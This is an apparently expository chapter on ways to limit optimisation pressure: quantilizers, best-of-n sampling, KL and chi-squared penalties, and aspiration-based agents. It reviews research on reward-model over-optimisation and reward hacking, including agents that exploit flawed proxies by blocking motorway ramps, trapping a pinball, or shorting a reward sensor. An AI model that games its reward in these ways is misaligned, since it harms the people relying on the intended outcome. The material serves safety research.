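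The usual methods for keeping a model close to a reference policy are **best-of-n sampling**, which returns the highest-scoring of n answers, and a **KL penalty**, which deducts points during training as the model moves away from that policy. Best-of-n sampling has a cost multiplier of at most n, but with a KL penalty the multiplier can be in the thousands even when the model seems to have hardly moved.

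### The best of n draws

Best-of-n sampling is a batch quantilizer that keeps one candidate out of n, so the cap proved earlier for batches limits its multiplier to n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probabilities. Let F(a) be the probability that a single draw from D scores no higher than action a, and let G(a) be the probability that it scores strictly lower. All n draws score no higher than a with probability F(a)ⁿ. If no two actions tie, the method therefore returns a with probability

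F(a)ⁿ − G(a)ⁿ

In the running example, the best of ten draws is action E 9.6 per cent of the time, action D 55.6 per cent and action C 32 per cent. The average score is 5.7. The 0.1-quantilizer has the same cap and averages 6.5, which is the highest average possible under that cap by the optimality theorem. Best-of-ten scores lower because about a third of its batches contain neither D nor E.

By another measure, best-of-ten stays closer to D. The KL divergence used in this section is the average of ln(agent's probability ÷ D's probability) over the agent's own actions, in nats. A 0.1-quantilizer multiplies the probability of everything it keeps by 10, so its divergence is ln 10, or 2.30 nats. For best-of-n sampling, the usual formula is

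ln n − (n − 1)/n

which gives 1.40 nats at n = 10. The figure is lower because the multiplier tapers off. An answer at the very top of D's ranking becomes ten times as likely, one at the 90th percentile 3.9 times, and one at the median only 0.02 times.

Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula is only an upper bound on the divergence, though many papers treat it as exact. In their example, a model has two equally likely answers, so the divergence can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when every answer is very improbable, which is usually true of long answers. In the running example, which has only five actions, the true divergence for best-of-ten is 1.31 nats.

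Which method stays closer to D therefore depends on the measure. At a divergence of 1.40 nats, the average answer from best-of-ten is at the 91st percentile of D, while the average answer from a quantilizer, with q of about 0.25, is at the 88th. A 0.1-quantilizer, which has the same cap as best-of-ten, averages the 95th percentile.

The cap of n holds only if the program selects once, among complete answers. Beirami and colleagues also discuss a version that builds an answer in blocks and picks the best candidate for each block. This version generally achieves a similar balance of reward and divergence with an n ten times smaller, but its multipliers compound across blocks, as a step-by-step quantilizer's do across steps. With five blocks and four candidates for each, the multiplier for a complete answer is capped at 4⁵, or 1,024.

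### The policy that a KL penalty produces

With a KL penalty, the agent looks for the policy P that maximises

expected U − β × KL(P, D)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy has a simple form. Give each action a new probability

W(a) = D(a) × exp(U(a)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes these probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives U(a) = β ln(W(a)/D(a)) + β ln Z. If we substitute this into the objective, it becomes

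β ln Z − β × KL(P, W)

The first term doesn't depend on P. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when P equals W, so W is the best policy.

With β = 5, the agent in the running example raises the probability of action E from 1 per cent to 26 per cent. If E scored 40 instead of 20, the agent would choose it 95 per cent of the time. The higher score wouldn't change how a quantilizer or a best-of-n sampler behaves. Under a KL penalty, then, an agent can end up choosing a single exploit most of the time if its score is extremely high. The agent still can't take an action that has zero probability under D, since W(a) is then zero.

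### How a small divergence can hide a large harm

Suppose people take some action one time in a million, and an agent moves 1 per cent of its probability onto it while keeping everything else in proportion. The action becomes 10,000 times as likely. The divergence is

0.01 × ln(10,000) + 0.99 × ln(0.99) ≈ 0.08 nats

The factor of 10,000 enters the average as its logarithm, 9.2, with a weight of only 1 per cent. A quantilizer with the same divergence has a multiplier of about 1.09. If the action does a million points of hidden harm and no other action does any, the expected hidden harm is 1 point under D, at most 1.09 for the quantilizer and 10,000 for the other agent.

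A limit on divergence restricts rare disasters only very weakly. If people took the action one time in a trillion instead of one in a million, an agent allowed the same 0.08 nats of divergence could still take it about 0.4 per cent of the time. That change would reduce a quantilizer's risk by a factor of a million, but would only roughly halve the risk from this agent.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) makes a similar point about language models. Some changes to a model increase its divergence from the reference policy without affecting the reward, while a small, targeted change can alter its behaviour substantially and add little divergence.

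### Heavy-tailed errors

Whether an agent gains by concentrating on rare actions depends on how high those actions can score. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study proxies that equal the true utility plus an error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. They prove that when D's proxy scores are heavy-tailed, some policy has an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small divergence from D.

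The proof constructs such a policy. Pick a very high score t, and raise the total probability of all actions scoring above t to c/t. These actions add at least c to the average score, because c/t × t = c. Suppose the probability of exceeding t under D is 1/t³, and c is 10:

- With t = 1,000, the agent raises a probability of one in a billion to 1 per cent. The divergence is about 0.15 nats.
- With t = 1,000,000, it raises a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ to one in 100,000. The divergence is about 0.0003 nats.

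The gain in score is at least 10 in both cases, while the multiplier rises from ten million to ten trillion. If the high scores come from errors, the true utility stays close to D's average. Kwa and colleagues call this result "catastrophic Goodhart", although in their model the agent does no better than the reference policy. The agent may do far worse if the errors also come with hidden harm.

If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true utility, true utility rises without limit as the penalty weakens, provided that utility has no upper bound.

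A quantilizer only partly avoids this problem. Kwa and colleagues prove that if independent errors have sufficiently heavier tails than the true utility, the gain over D from accepting only samples above a threshold score shrinks to zero as the threshold rises. A quantilizer with a very small q may therefore gain nothing, although its cap of 1/q still holds.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models have heavy-tailed scores, using one model with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) and 16,000 sequences from a chat model. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, though the larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for token sequences that the larger model would overrate. If the chat model produced the best of these sequences 1 per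 cent of the time, its KL divergence from its original policy would be 13.35 nats, and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03.

This is reassuring about those two models, but the search covered only a tiny part of the possible text. A light-tailed error also doesn't guarantee success if the error depends on the true utility. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably why real models still over-optimise, and they conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why current training works. Designers could cap the reward, but then a stock-trading agent, for example, would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

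### A penalty that grows faster

The **chi-squared divergence** (χ²) is more sensitive to rare actions. It averages the ratio of probabilities itself instead of its logarithm:

χ² = Σ P(a) × (P(a)/D(a)) − 1

For the agent that takes the one-in-a-million action 1 per cent of the time, χ² is about 100, compared with a KL divergence of 0.08. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use a penalty of β times half of χ², which produces the policy

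P(a) = D(a) × max(0, (U(a) − λ)/β)

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The multiplier now rises in a straight line with the score, whereas under a KL penalty it rises exponentially. If the scores span a range of 10 and β is 1, the multiplier is at most 11 under the χ² penalty but could reach about 22,000 under the KL penalty.

In the next table, each method is set so that its average proxy score in the running example is 6.5. One column of net values assumes that action E does 100 points of hidden harm, and the other assumes that action D does 11.1. The expected hidden harm under the reference policy D is 1 in both cases.

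| Method | Chance of E | KL divergence (nats) | Net value if E is harmful | Net value if action D is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1-quantilizer | 10% | 2.30 | −3.5 | −3.5 |
| Best-of-14 | 13% | 1.59 | −6.6 | −0.6 |
| χ² penalty | 18% | 0.97 | −11.5 | 3.0 |
| KL penalty | 24% | 0.57 | −17.0 | 5.2 |

Ranking the methods by KL divergence reverses their ranking by worst case. A policy trained with the KL penalty raises its score by occasionally taking the highest-scoring action and otherwise stays close to the reference policy, so it does well unless that action is harmful. Exploits tend to have very high scores, so there is reason to worry that the top action is harmful. But a designer with good grounds to think the top scores are accurate would do better with the KL penalty.

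### Chi-squared penalties in practice

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive a guarantee from the χ² divergence. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r under the base policy. A new policy's gain in true reward, in standard deviations, is then at least

(proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

where the proxy gain is also in standard deviations. For a single decision, a q-quantilizer has a χ² of 1/q − 1. Suppose r is 0.8 and D's proxy scores follow a bell curve. With q = 0.2, the proxy gain is 1.40 and χ² is 4, so the true reward rises by at least 0.25 standard deviations. With q = 0.01, the bound is about −4.1 and guarantees no improvement at all.

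This bound allows hidden effects to be good or bad, unlike the quantilizer's cost bound, but the designer has to know the correlation. When disasters are rare, the correlation is as hard to measure as D's expected hidden cost.

For longer tasks, Laidlaw and colleagues apply the penalty to visit shares, like those in Kosoy's algorithm but counted for each pair of state and action. In a simulation of a diabetes patient, for example, the proxy reward gives too much weight to the price of insulin. If a policy gives slightly less insulin at each step than the base policy, the small changes compound and the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. The two policies' action probabilities are still close, so the problem shows up only when the states are compared.

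They tested the penalties on five tasks, training each version with five random seeds. In the traffic task, some of the cars are autonomous and the proxy is average speed. An agent trained without a penalty learned to block the on-ramps, which kept the motorway fast but left the cars on the ramps waiting indefinitely. The table gives the median true reward for each penalty at its best strength, where higher is better.

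| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL, action probabilities | χ², visit shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Any of these penalties is far better than none. Switching from action probabilities to visit shares seems to matter more than switching from KL to χ². In the pandemic task, a KL penalty on the visit shares of states did best, at −10.24. A language model answering a single prompt effectively makes one decision, so penalizing action probabilities is the same as penalizing visit shares. The gap there between 16.81 and 16.94 is smaller than the variation between seeds. Choosing the best penalty strength also requires measuring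 the true reward, which designers often can't do. Laidlaw and colleagues mention quantilizers as an alternative but did not test one.

### Over-optimisation in language models

Gao and colleagues measured how the true reward changes as a language model optimises a proxy. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to label pairs of answers instead. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then optimised against the small models and scored the results with the large one.

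The large model's score rose at first and later fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the curve for best-of-n sampling was

true score = d × (α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning

true score = d × (α − β ln d)

Here α and β are constants fitted separately for each method, and β is unrelated to the penalty strength. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n curve to data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. Larger reward models and more training data raised the peak.

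Their KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but brought no measurable gain in the true score, so its effect resembled stopping the training early. They warn that this result could depend on the training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning diverged far more than best-of-n sampling for the same amount of optimisation, and they advise against using KL divergence to compare different methods.

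The pattern also appears in methods that train a language model directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality. Correcting for answer length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

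Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, call a limit on divergence from a reference policy the "consensus recipe" against over-optimisation, and work out how large a divergence the training data can support. If people have compared M pairs of answers and the limit is K nats, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of ln M or K, whichever is smaller. The limit should therefore grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. When ln M is the smaller, doubling the gain requires raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion.

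They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge, smaller models as proxies, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation. But their theory treats the true rewards of answers as independent draws from a bell curve, which describes better and worse answers to ordinary prompts but leaves out the rare, extremely harmful action that motivates a quantilizer.

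### How many samples are too many?

For best-of-n sampling, Huang and colleagues prove a limit on the damage from a faulty reward model. Let ε² be the reward model's average squared error on answers from D. Selection multiplies this average by at most n, as it would a hidden cost, so the average error in the selected answers is at most √(nε²). With ε = 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, this limit is 0.1 at n = 100 and 1, the whole scale, at n = 10,000. They also construct cases in which the loss grows at about this rate.

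A larger n also makes it more likely that the batch contains a good answer, so n controls both how widely best-of-n searches and how much it risks over-optimising the score. InferenceTimePessimism, an alternative to best-of-n, separates the two. It draws a batch to estimate λ in the χ² formula, then accepts each candidate with a probability that depends on its score. Extra draws bring the result closer to the χ² policy but don't increase the selection pressure, which β controls.

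They compared the methods on school mathematics problems with Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, drawing up to 8,192 answers per problem. With the weakest of four reward models, best-of-n left accuracy 5.6 per cent below the base model's, while the alternative, at its best setting, was 0.9 per cent above it. With the strongest, best-of-n gained 13.1 per cent and the alternative 12.4. Many of the differences across their tasks were not statistically significant. Heavy selection can evidently still improve accuracy when the reward model is good and answers are simply right or wrong.

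Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that expected true reward has at most one turning point as n grows. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. This theorem, which they call the "inevitability of reward hacking", implies that a simple search can find the best n, but not that every proxy eventually fails. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, runs this search using a sample of answers with known true rewards. Where human ratings are too expensive, they recommend using a stronger judge, which helps only if that judge detects the harm.

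One test used a proxy that was corrupted only for the top 5 per cent of 60,000 answers. From around n = 50, choosing randomly among the n candidates, with higher-scoring ones more likely, gave about 10 per cent more true reward than always choosing the highest-scoring one. This softer version keeps the cap of n because it still returns one of n draws from D.

Khalaf and colleagues also propose sampling n candidates, where n is one plus a random number from a Poisson distribution, and keeping the best. When every score is a percentile between 0 and 1, this comes within 0.007 nats of the KL-optimal policy with the same average score. Percentiles also remove the worst feature of the KL penalty, because no exploit can score above 1. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy makes the top answer only about ten times as likely as the reference policy does. This limit applies to the exact optimum, and a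 model trained to approximate it may exceed the limit.

Two papers from 2026 modify best-of-n sampling. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block judge it by how often its answer beats one from the reference model, instead of by average reward. They find that it can still exploit errors in the reward model, and offer a variant that provably doesn't and keeps the best possible statistical performance. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* adjusts the temperature of the reference model, which controls how evenly it spreads its probability over answers. In quantilizer terms, this changes D before selection. The method also combines several models and tunes their weights, which reduced reward hacking in mathematics and questions about images.

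### What the usual methods gain

The main advantage of training with a KL penalty is that reinforcement learning can reach a one-in-a-billion answer in small steps. The trained model then needs only one draw per answer, whereas a quantilizer or best-of-n sampler would need about a billion. Learning in small steps is also why the method can go so far beyond anything D makes likely.

KL divergence is also easier to work with over long answers. The total for an answer is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, so developers can estimate it from a sample of the model's own output. The largest multiplier is harder to estimate this way, because it may belong to an answer that no sample contains.

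Best-of-n sampling makes no answer more than n times as likely as it was under the reference policy, a cap as firm as a quantilizer's. It needs no further training, and Beirami and colleagues find that an n below 1,000 is enough for a very good balance between quality and divergence from the reference policy. However, it requires generating n answers for every prompt. Developers can avoid doing this repeatedly by training a model on the winning answers, as Meta did with Llama 2, but they then lose the firm cap.

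When a chatbot's typical failure is a mediocre answer, average quality matters most, and a KL penalty or best-of-n sampling with a moderate n may be enough. A quantilizer achieves a lower score for the same KL divergence from the reference policy, which is easier to justify when a single rare action could cause enough harm to outweigh the benefit of all the ordinary answers.

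## Experiments in games and control tasks

Direct tests of quantilizers have been small, using a gridworld in 2017 and two control tasks and a pinball game in 2019. In both sets of tests, quantilizers earned more true reward than agents that maximised the proxy reward, but it is much less clear that they beat plain imitation. Larger experiments in board games and simulated driving use other methods to keep agents close to human data, and measure how human-like the resulting behaviour is.

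### Sampling from high-reward states

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues study agents whose reward signal is wrong in some states. In one of their examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then outputs the maximum reward. Every state has a true reward and an observed reward, both between 0 and 1. The agent sees only the observed reward, which may differ from the true one in corrupt states.

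Without some assumption about the corruption, no agent can do well, because it can't tell whether the reward for the shower or the reward for baking cakes is wrong. Everitt and colleagues measure performance by **regret**, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than an agent that knows the true rewards. If any corruption is possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

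They therefore assume that at most m of the N states are corrupt and that the agent can reach any state and stay there. They also assume that good rewards are common, in the sense that for any threshold δ, at most a fraction δ of the states have a true reward below δ. Their quantilizer explores until it has visited every state. It then picks a random state with an observed reward of at least δ, goes there and stays.

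The base distribution D is uniform over states here and uses no human data. The cut-off is a score instead of a fraction of D. This normally sets no fixed limit on the cost multiplier, but the assumption that good rewards are common provides one. If we ignore corrupt states whose observed scores are too low, at least (1 − δ)N states meet the cut-off, so no state becomes more than 1/(1 − δ) times as likely as under a uniform choice.

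In the worst case, all m corrupt states qualify and are worth nothing, while the others are worth exactly δ. The agent's average true reward per step is then at least

δ × (1 − m/((1 − δ)N))

This is highest at δ = 1 − √(m/N), where it equals (1 − √(m/N))². No agent can average more than 1, so the regret per step is at most 1 − (1 − √(m/N))². That bound is about 0.06 if one state in 1,000 is corrupt, and 0.36 if one in 25 is. Under the same assumptions, an agent that maximises observed reward can have a regret close to 1, and so can a Bayesian agent that tries to work out the true reward.

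Random choice helps because the corrupt states tend to be the ones a maximizer prefers. It would achieve nothing if they were scattered at random. The benefit also depends on whether the agent randomises over states or actions. Suppose one action leads to a sound state worth just under 1, and 99 actions lead to a corrupt state that appears to be worth 1. An agent that sometimes tries a random action will nearly always land in the corrupt state, whereas a quantilizer that samples states chooses each state half the time.

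Everitt and colleagues tested this on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0. The grid had one, two or four goal tiles, each worth 0.9, and the empty tiles were worth 0.1. They compared the quantilizer with Q-learning, which usually takes the action with the highest learned Q-value, and with a softmax version that chooses more randomly. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps each. The last column gives the reward that exact sampling would produce, which is 0.9 times the share of goal tiles among the qualifying tiles.

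| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax | Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.8 | Exact sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.035 | 0.378 | 0.133 | 0.049 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.074 | 0.594 | 0.621 | 0.504 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.111 | 0.738 | 0.666 | 0.765 | 0.72 |

All three thresholds admit the same tiles, so δ should make no difference. The results are close to exact sampling with two or four goals, but fall well short of it with one goal at the higher thresholds. The sampling rule doesn't explain that shortfall, so the cause is presumably how the agents learned or were implemented.

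The averages also obscure large differences between runs. An agent that settles on a goal tile earns about 0.9 per step, while one that settles on the corrupt tile earns nothing. With two or four goals, the standard deviation between runs was 0.32 to 0.45. The proved bound doesn't apply to this grid because most of its tiles are worth only 0.1.

In most tasks an agent can't collect reward by standing still. The natural extension is to sample among high-reward policies, but Everitt and colleagues show how this can fail. If there are many ways to reach and leave one corrupt state, most of the high-reward policies may be different routes to the same false reward. Their general agent therefore requires each candidate policy to draw its reward from its own set of states, and it favours policies with larger sets. It has to estimate the value of every policy, so they offer it only as theory. (With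 a human base distribution, the number of routes matters less than how often people take them.)

They speculate that, in the boat race, an agent allowed to give up about 20 per cent of its score could choose among a large range of winning policies.

### Mountain Car, Hopper and Video Pinball

Carey added the human demonstrations that the gridworld lacked. He changed the rewards in three standard test environments so that the proxy differed from the true reward.

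| Task | Proxy reward | True reward | Human recordings | What the proxy maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | How far right the car is at each step | −1 per step until the car reaches the flag | 901 | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
| Hopper | Average forward lean at the ankle | 1 per step, plus distance moved forwards | 3,835 | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | In-game score | Score minus a penalty for time the ball spends between the upper-right bumpers | 380 | Trapped the ball between those bumpers |

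Carey recorded the Mountain Car games himself. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, he and a student volunteer played for about four hours. The pinball games came from a public dataset. The Hopper proxy was plausible because people whose robots leaned further forward also tended to do better on the true reward.

The imitator cloned all the recordings, whereas the quantilizers copied only the best-scoring ones. Carey trained the maximizer by reinforcement learning, using SARSA in Mountain Car, PPO in Hopper and Rainbow in Video Pinball. He reports results over five random seeds. His description of the method gives values of q from 0.125 to 0.5, but his results figure lists 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01. The discrepancy matters because the clearest success came at q = 0.01, which is outside the range he describes.

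The quantilizers earned more true reward than the maximizers in all three tasks. In Hopper, the 0.01-quantilizer also did substantially better than imitation, but quantilizers with larger values of q did not. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Carey claims in the abstract that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks", which is true of the maximizers but not of the imitators.

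Quantilizing worked best in Hopper, although the theory gives more reason to expect success in Video Pinball. A quantilizer's guarantee requires a limit on how much better an action can be than its score. Only Video Pinball has such a limit, because the bumper penalty can never become a bonus. In Hopper, hidden effects can be good or bad without limit.

This is partly because a guarantee covers the worst hidden cost consistent with the demonstrations, whereas each experiment has one particular hidden cost. In Hopper, the recordings with the best proxy scores also showed better hopping, so a network that copied the top hundredth (about 38 games) learned from better players. The theory does not guarantee this, and a different proxy could have favoured worse players.

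As q fell, the agents' proxy scores rose in Mountain Car and Hopper, as they should, but showed no clear trend in Video Pinball. Selection therefore seems to have had little effect in Video Pinball, possibly because it left so few games. A quantilizer that doesn't raise the proxy score gains nothing by departing from imitation. In Mountain Car, the ranking may have favoured the wrong games, because a car that lingers on the right-hand hill keeps collecting proxy reward, while a car that finishes quickly stops collecting it.

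Carey also points to learning errors, since his agents had only samples from D. The Hopper agents show how far a trained network could stray from the quantilizer's distribution. Human players pushed each joint forwards, backwards or not at all. The networks predicted the probability of each push and then applied the average push. If half the selected players pushed forwards at some point and half pushed backwards, the robot would do nothing even though none of those players chose to, so the 1/q cap does not hold for an agent that acts this way.

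Carey concludes that quantilizing may be useful well beyond the cases where it has a guarantee, for instance when the true reward is fairly close to the proxy. The Hopper results fit this conclusion, but five seeds on three small tasks are weak evidence for a general rule.

### Cloning the best recordings

Training a network on the best-scoring recordings is also a common baseline in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from stored data without further trial and error. The paper that introduced the Decision Transformer, a network that generates actions to fit a requested return, includes a baseline that imitates only the top x per cent of recorded episodes.

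This is an approximate quantilizer with q = x/100. An agent that replayed one of the top 10 per cent of trajectories at random would be a batch quantilizer over whole episodes, with a multiplier of at most 10. A network trained on those trajectories learns which action tends to follow each situation and can join the start of one episode to the end of another.

Suppose a designer has 100 recordings of delivery trips and trains a network on the ten fastest. Five of those ten drivers skipped the first filling station, and the other five skipped the second. One driver among the 100 skipped both and ran out of fuel. If the network sees the road but not the fuel gauge, it skips each station half the time, so it skips both on a quarter of its trips. A quantilizer that replayed whole trips from the fastest ten would never skip both. Its cap on the chance of skipping both would be 10 per cent, ten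 times the rate among the 100 drivers.

Another weakness of ranking episodes by return is that it keeps lucky episodes as well as skilful ones, just as scoring a candidate by one noisy trial can reward luck. Designers who use top-percentage cloning as a quantilizer therefore need to test the trained network itself.

### Matching human moves

Neither Carey nor Everitt and colleagues measured whether their quantilizers behaved like people. Other researchers have measured this for game-playing agents, but those agents are not quantilizers. They trade reward against KL divergence from a model of human play, so no chosen q limits how much more likely a rare action can become.

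In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) began with networks that imitate human chess and Go players. The chess networks had each learned from about 10 million online games by players in one rating band, and the Go network from about 73,000 professional games. They then added a search through possible continuations, with a setting that controls how strongly the search favours moves that the network predicts a person would play.

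They counted how often the program's first choice was the move the human played. The figures are percentages, with a standard error of about 0.1 or less.

| Players | Imitation alone | Search, best setting | Search, weakest pull towards human play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1 | 51.3 | 47.4 |
| Chess, rated about 1500 | 52.4 | 52.9 | 50.1 |
| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2 | 54.3 | 52.4 |
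| Go professionals | 57.8 | 58.5 | 57.1 |

At some settings, the program predicted people slightly better than the imitation network did and won more than 90 per cent of its games against it. Imitation alone had produced a player weaker than the people it copied, at least at the higher ratings. Strong players plan ahead, and a program that also plans ahead matches them more closely. Some optimisation can therefore make an agent more human-like than its own imitation model, but when the pull towards that model was too weak, the search became less human-like than imitation.

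Jacob and colleagues also studied Diplomacy, a seven-player game of shifting alliances, in a version without messages between players. With a fairly strong penalty, their agent predicted human orders about as accurately as the imitation network and scored 1.4 times as much when playing against six copies of it. With a penalty 100 times weaker, it scored about 5 per cent more than search without a penalty and still predicted human orders about 6 per cent better. The weaker penalty therefore improved the score, which makes sense in a game where success depends on anticipating other players. Two earlier agents trained by reinforcement learning through self-play (games against copies of themselves) predicted only 29.1 and 37.8 per cent of human orders.

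Bakhtin and colleagues later applied the penalty during self-play training as well as during search. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reports that this produced Diplomacy agents that coordinate better with human partners.

### Driving among people

Cars trained by self-play practise only with copies of themselves, so they have no reason to keep to the side of the road people use, and they may drive much closer together than people would like. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, added a penalty for deviating from a policy cloned from 30 minutes of human driving. The only reward was 1 point for reaching the destination.

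Each agent drove a car among replayed recordings of human drivers in 10,000 traffic scenes it had not trained on. The regularised agent collided in 14.7 per cent of trials and reached its destination in 76 per cent. The same algorithm without the penalty collided in 27.3 per cent and reached its destination in 67 per cent. The clone collided about as often as the regularised agent but reached its destination in only 44 per cent of trials.

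The agents also drove more like people. On the training scenes, with the agent controlling every car, the average distance from the human's position at each moment fell by about 60 per cent. Out of 651 possible combinations of steering and acceleration, the regularised agent chose the same one as the human 3.25 per cent of the time, compared with 0.2 per cent without the penalty and 5.6 per cent for the clone. It also avoided many of the errors in its data. Replaying the recorded actions took cars off the road more than 12 per cent of the time, partly because of noise in the recordings, while the regularised agents went off the road 2 to 4 per cent of the time.

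A faster simulator later allowed much longer training. Cornelisse and Vinitsky had trained on about 140 million simulated steps. In 2026, Cornelisse and colleagues used 20 billion, equivalent to about 63 years of driving, and varied the amount of human data. They also deducted a point for a collision or for leaving the road. The next table gives results on 10,000 unseen scenes with replayed human traffic. "At fault" means the agent's own car caused the contact.

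| Human driving data | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Reached destination safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
| 52 days, imitation with fine-tuning | 1.6% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

Thirty minutes of data cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds but more than doubled the rate at which cars left the road. Cornelisse and Vinitsky had already seen cars leave the road more often as they strengthened the penalty, and attributed this to the agents copying some of the clone's mistakes.

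The agent scored 0.680 without human data and 0.725 with 30 minutes of it on a standard measure of how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic. More data did not raise the score further. The imitation model scored higher, at 0.755, but crashed more often, so driving more like a human is evidently not the same as driving more safely. A 2025 system by Chang and colleagues also produced human-like driving, using a large traffic model trained on 500,000 scenes as its reference.

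Both Cornelisse papers measure the KL divergence from the human policy to the agent's, which penalises the agent only lightly for actions people never take. Jacob and colleagues used one direction in chess and Go and the other in Diplomacy, and found that the choice made little difference to their results. The direction would matter a great deal for a guarantee against rare disasters, but none of these experiments tested such a guarantee.

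The driving tests are also too short to reveal such disasters. The ten thousand nine-second scenes total 25 hours, in which one regularised agent caused 62 collisions, or about one every 24 minutes. Some were hard to avoid, because replayed cars can't react and may cut in abruptly. Its collisions were less severe than those of the agent without human data: 2 per cent involved a change of speed above 15 miles an hour, compared with 23 per cent for the other agent. Cornelisse and colleagues leave open how well the results would transfer to real roads.

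The human data also slowed the cars down. Agents trained without it finished an episode in 38 steps on average, because discounting makes an early arrival worth more. Regularised agents took 64 steps, and their average error along the direction of travel was 5.6 metres, down from 13.3. Cornelisse and colleagues compare human drivers to satisficers, who want to arrive on time but not as early as possible. The regularised agents' reward was still highest for the earliest arrival, and only the penalty made them drive more slowly.

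## Agents that aim for a target return

The driving experiments used a penalty to slow the agent down, but designers can instead build the limit into the agent's goal. An **aspiration-based agent** tries to make its expected return equal to a target, called its **aspiration** and written ℵ (aleph).

Clément Dumas developed aspiration-based agents of this kind in 2023 during an internship under Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. An example with an orchard of 1,000 apples and a target ℵ of 20 shows how they differ from earlier designs. A maximizer picks all 1,000 apples. A satisficer has to average at least 20, so it may also pick all 1,000. An aspiration-based agent has to average exactly 20, so it would fail if it picked all 1,000 every time. For the same reason, it can't meet its goal by turning itself into a maximizer, as a satisficer could.

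Dumas (2023), in *Satisficing Reinforcement learning*, calls his agent an "ℵ-satisficer", but not in Herbert Simon's sense, because a maximizer also meets Simon's definition. Dumas notes that some earlier work used satisficing to find a near-optimal policy sooner. A Princeton senior thesis, *Adaptive, Satisficing Exploration* (2026), also treats good-enough policies as a step towards an optimal one, whereas an aspiration-based agent is meant to stay at its target.

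### A fixed fraction of the range

Dumas first tried a local rule. In each state, the agent finds the lowest and highest Q-values among its actions and aims for a point a fraction λ of the way between them:

local target = lowest Q + λ × (highest Q − lowest Q)

The agent minimises its return when λ = 0 and maximises it when λ = 1. If three actions have Q-values of 2, 5 and 10, and λ is 0.5, the local target is 6. No action has that value, so the agent randomises between the nearest actions below and above it, choosing the action with value 5 with probability 0.8 and the action with value 10 with probability 0.2.

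An agent can easily learn the rule with a modified form of Q-learning. Ordinary Q-learning moves its estimate for an action towards the reward just received plus γ times the highest Q-value in the next state. Dumas replaced that highest Q-value with the next state's local target, and another intern proved that the resulting estimates converge for every λ.

The designer can't tell from λ alone what return to expect. In Dumas's small example, the agent can collect 20 points only after entering a second state. It enters that state with probability λ and then earns 20λ points on average, so its expected return is 20λ². Setting λ to 0.5 gives 5 points, a quarter of the maximum. If the agent had to pass ten such choices in a row, the same λ would give about a thousandth of the maximum.

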